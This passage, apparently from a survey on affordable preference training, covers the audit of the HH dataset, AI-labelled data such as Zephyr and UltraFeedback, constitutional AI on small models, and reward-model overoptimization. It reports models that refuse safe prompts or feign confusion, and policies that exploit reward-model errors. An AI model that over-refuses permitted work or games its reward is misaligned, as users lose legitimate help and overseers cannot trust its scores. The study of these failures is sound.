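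The rankings were also poorly suited to RLHF because they compared replies written by people, whereas a reward model has to score replies written by the policy. When Kilcher and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its rating on a chat test rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. They suspected that this mismatch partly explained why they did not see the consistent gains OpenAI had reported. Because people had written the replies, volunteers also had few model answers to red-team. The team warned that its models might behave unsafely and recommended them for academic research only.

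### What the audit found in HH

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the red-team part of HH, which its users call the harmless part. It contains about 42,000 training conversations, each ending in a chosen answer that a crowdworker judged less harmful than the alternative. The auditors read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labeled a random 10%, about 4,200. They accepted the crowdworkers' ideas of what counted as harm and checked only whether the assistant had declined to go along with it.

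Only 11.8% of the chosen answers were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, producing nonsense, repeating the question or saying it did not understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because they answered the dangerous request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

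In one preference pair, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The rejected answer suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead.

These categories involve judgment, and the auditors labeled most conversations only once. When they labeled 400 of them a second time, the overall shares barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general picture holds because both rounds found about 60 acceptable answers or fewer. Strict labeling alone doesn't explain this result, since the auditors applied the same categories to a small set of harmlessness test questions and found 62% of the preferred answers acceptable and 12% harmful.

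The prompts also varied in severity. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. HH doesn't label severity, so training weights both kinds of conversation equally.

### How the lesser evil becomes the "harmless" answer

Crowdworkers could have judged every pair correctly and still produced this result. Of the 44,000 red-team comparisons, 42,000 came from Anthropic's earliest assistant, which had no preference training. If two-thirds of its answers to red-team prompts were harmful, and the two answers in a pair were independent, both would be harmful 44% of the time, leaving the worker no safe answer to choose.

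The collection method probably made this more common. Workers picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. By the third or fourth turn, the model was often responding in a dialogue where it had already agreed to help.

A reward model can learn from such pairs because its training loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of −3 and −5 fit a pair exactly as well as 5 and 3. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on an independent set of adversarial dialogues in which other people had marked each reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies got significantly lower scores, so the comparisons do contain information about harm.

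Problems arise when a team treats the chosen answer as a good example. A common recipe for DPO on HH begins with SFT on the chosen answers, ignoring the rejected ones. On the harmless part of HH, this SFT step trains the model to give harmful answers and to fail to understand questions, before any training on comparisons.

### What small models learned from it

To measure the effect, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no prior safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They used SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of HH, another on the full dataset, and a third on the full dataset minus every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

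They tested the results on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. They generated 25 answers to each prompt. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers that were refusals, first for unsafe prompts and then for safe ones.

| Base model | Helpful part only | Full HH | Full HH without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 61% / 34% | 49% / 23% |
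| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 0.1% | 44% / 16% | 39% / 17% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 0.1% | 63% / 26% | 59% / 21% |

A team that drops the harmless part of the dataset therefore gets a model that almost never refuses anything. The harmless part made a large difference despite its flaws, and a test that didn't count refusals supports this. In that test, each model made 25 attempts to continue each of a set of openings that tend to draw toxic text. GPT-2 trained on helpful data alone produced something toxic at least once for 54% of the openings, compared with 16% when trained on the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

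But much of what the models learned was to sound confused. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologized and said it did not understand the question, while the version trained on helpful data gave an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and 0.1% of outputs from the helpful-only version. This is to be expected, since 44.5% of the "harmless" answers in the training data were failures.

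The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. The auditors inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe prompts about identity from XSTest. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 88% for Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful part of HH, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model. The models seem to have learned to associate certain groups with harmful prompts. Removing the conversations with identity terms, about 4% of the total, lowered refusals of safe prompts for nearly every group. For GPT-2 and Pythia, it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 to 12 points.

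This experiment has limits. The models were small and old even in 2024, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models handle a mixture of helpful and harmless data much better. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which does not distinguish a principled refusal from a confused apology, and they cut answers off at 50 tokens. A model that apologized and then helped would have counted as refusing. The auditors also did not train a model on only the acceptable answers, so the experiment does not show how much careful cleaning would have helped.

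Many researchers who used HH were not looking for such problems. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cited Anthropic's work. They list 16 that used the dataset, half of them to benchmark a new training method without studying safety. About half of the 100 papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable result of making models safer. The audit suggests that the data caused part of this trade-off.

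### Random errors and systematic ones

Researchers have also tried to find and correct bad labels with software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program that flags labels likely to be wrong on several public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH, 48% in SHP and 6% in UltraFeedback. SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, also did poorly when researchers compared datasets at a fixed budget. UltraFeedback has AI labels that another team later re-scored.

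Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in HH, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently judged each answer on its own as good or bad. A harmful answer that a worker had correctly chosen over a worse one would then look like a mistake, so the figure for HH should not be read as a rate of human error.

Truly random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share η of labels gets flipped at random, the data will show A winning with probability

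(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

If A wins 90% of comparisons when the labels are correct, it still wins 74% after one label in five is flipped. The preference for A is weaker, but it doesn't reverse as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested how wrong preference labels affect training, using the helpful part of HH. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, with and without flipping some of the labels, and used GPT-5 to compare its answers with those of the model before DPO. The DPO model won 85% of the time with the original labels, 80% with a fifth of them flipped and 70% with two-fifths flipped. For a smaller Qwen model, the win rates were 75%, 68% and 58%.

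They then changed the loss so that errors would matter less. If Δ is the amount by which the model scores the labeled winner above the labeled loser, their loss is

loss = −log( (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ), with a = η / (1 − η)

When a is zero, this is the ordinary loss. The two losses differ when the model strongly disagrees with a label. With an assumed error rate of 20%, a is 0.25. If the labeled winner scores five points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes the gap toward the label with a force of 0.99, while the new loss pushes with a force of 0.02 and in effect ignores the pair. With the new loss, the Llama model won 91%, 90% and 86% of the time. The method needs no clean labels and costs nothing extra, so even the smallest team could use it. However, Wang and colleagues measured only helpfulness.

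Corrections for label noise work best when the errors are random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in the HH dataset based on answer length, creating a false preference for short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a method designed to resist noise did worse than plain DPO.

The main defect in HH, pairs in which both answers are harmful, is even less like random error. If the worker picked the milder answer, the label is correct, and a noise correction that flipped it would make the data worse. Someone has to read the answers to find these pairs.

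### Adding a few clean labels

A small team might combine a large, messy dataset with a small, carefully checked one. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on datasets that label each answer separately as good or bad. They kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest with a probability that varied from answer to answer, because people make more mistakes on some questions than on others.

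CleanRM first trains a small network to estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that someone marked a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that someone marked a bad answer as good. The observed and true probabilities of a "good" label are related by

P(marked good) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(truly good) + ν

If people mark 10% of good answers as bad (μ) and 20% of bad answers as good (ν), and they mark 48% of answers of some type as good, then 40% of those answers are actually good. The network adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones for answers with similar content. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels, with a loss that uses these estimates to cancel the errors on average.

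On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, an uncorrected reward model explained 65% of the variation in the clean test labels, and CleanRM explained 80%. The best competing method explained 77% with clean labels and almost exactly the same without them, so most of the improvement over the uncorrected model does not require clean labels.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with CleanRM. For a Llama model of the same size, the scores were 0.52 and 0.70. This is the most direct evidence here that label errors affect the finished model's safety. But the researchers created the errors themselves and treated the original labels as clean. The method also does not yet work on preference pairs, the format HH uses,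 and the safety scores don't measure whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

### What a small team can afford to check

A team could have discovered the problem in HH with very little work. A random sample of 100 chosen answers would have contained about 44 harmful ones, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A sample of 400 would have halved that margin and taken about 13 hours to read, at two minutes per answer. A short script can count how often identity terms appear in each part of the dataset.

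Checking the data first helps a team make better decisions about how to use it. A team could then have kept the comparisons for a reward model and left the chosen answers out of SFT. It could also have balanced the identity terms by adding harmless questions about the same groups, instead of deleting conversations and losing some refusals of unsafe prompts.

Cleaning the whole set would mean reading all 42,000 harmless conversations, which at the same speed would take 1,400 hours, most of a working year. If the audit's rate holds, about 5,000 acceptable answers would remain. That may be enough, since Meta's SFT used only a few thousand safety examples. But they would all come from a weak model from 2022, and few would show how to handle a harmful request thoughtfully.

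Clean labels in the style of CleanRM fall between these options. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels leveled off at about 3% of the training data, or roughly 2,900 labels, which would cost $15,000 to $59,000 at $5 to $20 each. When Pan and colleagues corrupted only 5% of the other labels, adding more clean labels made almost no difference, so a team should estimate its error rate before buying them.

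The cheapest way to check all 42,000 conversations is to have a model read them, which would cost less than one cent per judgment, or under $420 in total. Chehbouni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 70B in 2024 but discarded the results as too noisy. A small classifier trained on their own 4,200 labels did better. It correctly identified about 80% of both the harmful answers and the failures, but only 52% of the acceptable answers, which a team would most want to keep. Newer models would probably sort the answers more reliably, and a few hundred hand-labeled conversations would be enough to test this.

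## Late 2023 onward: replacing human labels with AI labels

A model that can check preference labels for less than a cent each can also produce them. In late 2023, this let small teams restore preference training without hiring labelers or reusing old crowdworker data. The clearest early example is Zephyr-7B, a chatbot released in October 2023 by Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open models and datasets.

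### How Hugging Face built Zephyr

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes two training steps, both starting from other people's data. The first was SFT of Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on the public dataset UltraChat. It held 1.47 million dialogues that another team had generated with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. A chatbot trained on all of them made capitalization errors and often opened with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The Zephyr team corrected the capitalization and filtered the dialogues to favor helpful answers and remove the disclaimers, which left about 200,000.

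The second step was DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. Each prompt came with four answers from different models, and GPT-4 had graded every answer. Tunstall and colleagues marked the answer with the highest average grade as chosen and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always using the lowest-graded answer, to get more varied and more difficult pairs.

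Hugging Face staff did no labeling. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, which would cost $64 to $128 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The largest Llama 2-Chat, which is ten times Zephyr's size and was trained on 1.4 million human comparisons, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2-Chat won 92.7%. GPT-4 had also graded Zephyr's training data, and the Zephyr team warned that GPT-4 tends to favor models distilled from it.

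Preference training accounted for part of the result. With SFT alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and one pass of DPO raised that to 7.00. Replacing DPO with a second round of SFT on the top-graded UltraFeedback answers lowered the score to 6.19, so the benefit came from comparing good answers with worse ones, not just from seeing good ones. On AlpacaEval, however, DPO made almost no difference.

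Tunstall and colleagues wrote that their work "does not consider safety considerations of the models". They called safety an important subject for future work and said that synthetic data for it was harder to curate. According to the model's documentation page, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also left it "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so".

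When the team asked for a scam text message, both the SFT model and the final model wrote one. The final model added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The team noted that adding red-teaming examples to the DPO data would probably have helped.

In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, Zephyr complied with 87.5% of the requests and the largest Llama 2-Chat with 12.3%. AI labels do not explain the whole gap, because Mistral's own chatbot, built on the same pretrained model as Zephyr, complied with 90.2%. Zephyr's training contained little that would have taught it to refuse, and a version with added safety training complied with 35.9%. Vicuna-13B, trained only on ChatGPT conversations, complied with 32.3%. It started from a different pretrained model, but it had probably also picked up refusals from ChatGPT.

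### What GPT-4 graded

Any team that downloads *UltraFeedback* also adopts the questions that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, covering everyday requests, language tasks and questions with false premises. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the small Alpaca. They included several sizes of the same model family so that no one writing style would always get high grades.

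GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the grades more consistent, the team wrote a description of each score, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once and required a reason for every grade. GPT-4 did not grade harmlessness. In their impact statement, Cui and colleagues say they intentionally added no safety-oriented conversations, so models trained on the data could still behave unethically when prompted adversarially.

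For helpfulness, GPT-4 was about as reliable a judge as a person. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback also predicted human choices in four other datasets with 66.8% accuracy, better than the open reward models the team compared it with.

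Many pairs still have doubtful labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings. One reason for the disagreements is that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers the same score. Removing the pairs the reward model disagreed with improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks, and requires only enough computing to score the answers.

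### What averaging the grades hides

Zephyr averages each answer's four grades into a single score. This works well when one answer is better in every respect, but it can hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

Suppose a user asks for a scam text message. One model writes it and gets grades of 5 for following instructions, 4 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, an average of 4.5. Another model refuses and explains why. It gets 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for the other two, an average of 3. The scam message becomes the chosen answer, and DPO makes such messages more likely and such refusals less likely.

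Adding a grade for harmlessness would not necessarily fix this, because averaging lets good writing compensate for harm. If the scam message got a 1 and the refusal a 5, their averages would be 3.8 and 3.4, and the scam message would still win. Meta avoided this problem in Llama 2-Chat by letting the safety score override the helpfulness score when harm was likely. The final pairs also omit the grades, so a team that downloads only the pairs cannot tell which ones involved such a conflict.

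*Helpful or Safe?* describes a 2026 test of what the averaged labels favor, using three scorers on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, one of them trained without UltraFeedback, scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A safety scorer did so in only 45.2%. That scorer was a component of the second general model, so the different result probably comes from the criterion rather than the underlying model.

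With 500 pairs, random labels would give a result at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time (p = 0.033), so the labels may lean slightly toward the less safe answer. But the pairs were randomly sampled from a dataset with no deliberate safety content, and a safety scorer has little basis for distinguishing two answers about, say, cooking. The more cautious conclusion is that UltraFeedback's labels carry almost no information about safety, so training on them doesn't tell a team whether its model will refuse harmful requests.

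One remedy, proposed in *HRLAIF* (2024), is to give the labeling model different instructions for different kinds of prompt. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the labeling model checks the final answer before it looks at the reasoning. For harmlessness, it decides whether a prompt and answer are harmful, and the model in training then rewrites any harmful answer as a harmless one. If the labeling model recognizes the harm and the rewrite removes it, the resulting pair contains one harmful answer and one harmless one.

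### What a fixed budget buys

The main reason to accept these limits is price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. It put a human-labeled pair at $1.30, a low estimate that favors human data, based on the reported bill for a large Anthropic red-teaming project in 2022. A synthetic pair, whose conversation and label both came from open-weight models, cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

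| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | about 1.27 million | about 670,000 |

At Interconnects' higher estimate of $5 to $20 a label, $400 would buy only 20 to 80 human judgments.

An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data by playing a user with a randomly assigned persona, writing the conversation and producing two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the two answers 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO. Another open-weight model judged how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers from existing datasets.

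For helpfulness, most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Two of the models then leveled off. The third, Olmo, fell from a win rate of 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra examples from one small generator add little new information. Their entire set of about 105,000 helpfulness pairs cost $1,068, so they did not test a $13,000 synthetic dataset.

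Human data showed the opposite pattern. With up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, the models barely improved on their untrained versions. With $13,000 of it, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result. For summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Training the Qwen model on 230 human examples cut its win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to undo the loss. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better kind.

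The type of human data mattered too. Models trained on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, did worse than models with no training at all, in every model family. Votes reflect humor and visibility as well as usefulness, and a forum comment is a poor example of how an assistant should write. Restricting the topics and filtering by vote score did not close the gap. Models trained on HH performed better than those trained on SHP but worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH.

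These results strongly support starting with synthetic data when money is short, with two reservations. First, the judge was a language model and may share the biases of the model that labeled the synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues checked it on 50 comparisons per task, and for helpfulness it agreed with the two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. Second, and more important, the experiment measured helpfulness and summarization, and a model could do very well on both while complying with every harmful request.

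### AI labels that taught harmlessness

AI labels can improve safety when the labeling model is asked about safety. The best evidence is from Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee, Phatale and colleagues used Anthropic's HH pairs and changed only the labels. They trained one reward model on the crowdworkers' choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. They then trained a small version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning against each reward model.

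The labeling model read a conversation and two possible replies, then gave a probability that each reply was better. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. In some prompts, they also asked for reasoning before the choice or included worked examples. For the harmlessness part of the dataset, the model judged which reply was safer.

Human evaluators judged 64% of answers harmless before reinforcement learning, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The two kinds of labels improved helpfulness about equally. Evaluators preferred the trained model to its starting point 63% of the time with AI labels and 64% with human labels.

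PaLM 2 had agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs, so its labels were not simply more accurate versions of theirs. It may have applied a more consistent standard than the crowdworkers, who had often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. But new labels could not fix the pairs in which both answers were harmful, the main defect found in the later audit of HH.

Lee and colleagues measured the share of harmless answers without also testing for over-refusal, so the model trained with AI labels could have gained some of its lead by declining more often. Its labels also came from a much larger model than the one being trained. In a summarization test, agreement with human choices fell from 78% with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 63% with the smallest. A team that uses a small labeler to save money may therefore get much worse labels, although reinforcement learning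 with the small labeler still produced better summaries than SFT alone.

AI labels have also become even cheaper relative to human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper. At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, a complete synthetic helpfulness pair is about 130 times cheaper than a human one.

### When a stronger model writes the chosen answers

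AI can replace people in both judging answers and writing them. A common shortcut combines the two by treating a strong model's answer as chosen and the student model's answer as rejected. This removes the need for a judge, since the label depends only on which model wrote the answer.

In *More is Less* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this shortcut against several alternatives. They gave six pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, half of it on safety data. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, varying only where the answers came from and who or what labeled them. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench test and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5, the most harmful grade.

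The table gives the attack success rate for five kinds of training pairs. For the pairs in the third and fifth columns of figures, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a group.

| Model | GPT-4o's answer over the student's | Human-chosen answer over the student's | Best over worst from 11 models | Original human-labeled pairs | Best over worst of the student's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
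| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 51% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 64% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 56% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

All six models were safest when they learned from their own answers. With 100 prompts per model, a gap of a few points means little, but every model was at least 29 points less safe when it learned from GPT-4o's answers instead. Prompts from the harmless part of HH gave the same pattern.

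A team that checked only general ability would have missed this. In parallel training runs on UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3.1 averaged between 56% and 58% on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, whichever source the training answers came from. The other models varied just as little.

Wang and colleagues explain the safety result as shortcut learning. DPO rewards a model for raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, but the loss doesn't depend on how the model tells them apart. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the student can lower the loss by recognizing GPT-4o's style, without learning which answers are safe. When both answers are the student's own, they share a style, so the student is more likely to learn to tell them apart by safety.

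Two observations support this account. The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, as expected if the task were too easy, but fell slowly with the student's own answers. A simple linear classifier trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones also separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately hard to separate. Pairs that were nearly impossible to separate also gave poor results, probably because their labels carried too little information about safety.

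Researchers still don't know what the shortcut consists of. Wang and colleagues tried matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, removing stray formatting, and keeping only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively, after them. Some subtler feature of style may be responsible, or the account may be incomplete.

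In the column for human-chosen answers, pairing answers from a human-labeled dataset with the student's answers worked as badly as using GPT-4o's answers. The original human-labeled pairs did much better. This matters for judging AI labels because the damage seems to come from the mismatch between the two sources, regardless of who preferred the chosen answer.

UltraFeedback also mixes sources, but its design is closer to the pool of 11 models, in which a judge compares answers and any model can supply the chosen one. That approach performed about as well as human-labeled pairs in most cases. Zephyr's weakness on harmful requests is therefore easier to explain by its lack of safety data than by UltraFeedback's mix of models.

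The safest recipe in this experiment is also affordable for a small team. The student writes several answers to each harmful prompt, and an existing reward model picks the best and the worst. This requires no human labels or calls to a commercial model, but someone must already have trained the reward model on data that lets it recognize harm. Wang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

### Constitutional AI on small models

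Anthropic used a model's own answers for safety training before Zephyr existed. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that needs no human labels for harmlessness. It starts with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful. The model answers a red-team prompt, criticizes its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. SFT on the rewritten answers produces a safer model. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to similar principles, and reinforcement learning then uses these AI labels.

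A small team can copy most of this cheaply because Anthropic published its principles and prompts. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) tried it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while Anthropic's model had about 52 billion parameters. Zhang first taught the pretrained model to follow instructions with a public dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then answered harmful questions from HH, criticized its answers and revised them, which produced 10,000 examples for SFT. Finally, the model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs to train the model with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

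The method reduced the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 71% to 42%. It also made the model noticeably less useful, lowering its average MT-Bench score from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn of the conversation.

The model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the model's revised answers contained strings of repeated emojis, and SFT on those answers taught the model to repeat itself. Zhang suggests that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves, but dirty training data is a simpler explanation, and a filter for repeated text might have prevented the problem. Zhang proposed having another model clean the revisions but did not test this.

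One of Zhang's examples shows a weakness in the labels too. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective at getting away with it. One answer claims it can't help because the question would take an immense amount of research. The other points out that bank robbery is a serious crime and that success does not make it admirable. GPT-4o preferred the first. As with many "harmless" answers in HH, the chosen reply avoids harm by failing at the task, and training on it teaches the model to make excuses. The principle in the prompt covered only which answer was less harmful, so GPT-4o had no instruction to penalize a bad excuse.

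Small models also differ in how well they can criticize themselves. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After disabling each model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in its internal activity, they had the model answer 90 harmful requests, criticize each answer and rewrite it. They did no further training, so the experiment tests the self-criticism and rewriting that constitutional AI relies on, not a model trained with that method.

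Self-criticism clearly reduced harm in the two models built on Llama 3.1. It worked best in the one DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, which removed all harmful content in several categories. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 frequently failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer.

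Disabling refusals may have caused part of this difference. It hardly affected the Llama models on other tests, but it cut Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 74% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models still have the relevant knowledge and that better prompts might help them use it. If so, a small model may be more reliable at choosing the safer of two answers than at writing a critique, and a team with a little money for a stronger model would do best to spend it on the critiques.

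## Shrinking, borrowing or removing the reward model

A team with cheap preference pairs still has to turn them into a training signal. The industrial pipelines used a reward model for this, which required extra memory and a slow reinforcement-learning stage. Small teams have reduced these demands by training a smaller reward model, by using a scorer that someone else has built, or by replacing the reward model with DPO, as Hugging Face did for Zephyr.

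### How a policy outruns its reward model

A reward model only approximates people's judgments. A policy that keeps raising its score will eventually do so by exploiting the model's errors, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring this with people is expensive because each measurement needs many new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth.

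They had a policy write pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

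Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimization. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no further training. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. These curves fitted the gold scores:

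best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers quality. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, but they tested the first one by fitting it to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the scores for samples of up to 60,000.

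With reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore did little to speed up the early gains, but it allowed training to go on longer before quality declined.

An example with invented coefficients shows the size of the effect. Suppose α is 1 for both of two reward models, and β is 0.5 for the small one and 0.4 for the large one. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which gives these gold scores:

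| KL divergence from the start | Small reward model (β = 0.5) | Large reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Lowering β by a fifth raises the best achievable score by about a third. At a divergence of 55, optimizing against the small reward model has returned the policy to its starting score. A team tracking only its own reward model's scores would see them rise steadily down the table.

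More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss resist overoptimization equally well, however they reached it. If so, a team can make up for a small reward model with more comparisons, which AI labels have made cheap.

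A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Pairing a small reward model with a large policy is therefore not reckless in itself. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

Gao and colleagues used that same reward model as their gold standard, so they measured answers against an approximation of what labelers wanted. The gold model's labels also contained no random errors, whereas human labelers often disagree. A high gold score meant that an answer was generally preferred, not that it was harmless.

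Adding a KL penalty, though common practice, did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warned that this could depend on their settings, and Meta had found the penalty useful. If the finding holds, a small team loses little by dropping the penalty but needs another way to tell when to stop training.

### What a larger reward model buys in practice

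Later experiments used ordinary benchmarks instead of the gold model, and larger reward models showed less of an advantage. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7% on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. PPO with four sampled answers per prompt raised the average to 52.3% using the smaller reward model and 53.5% using the larger.

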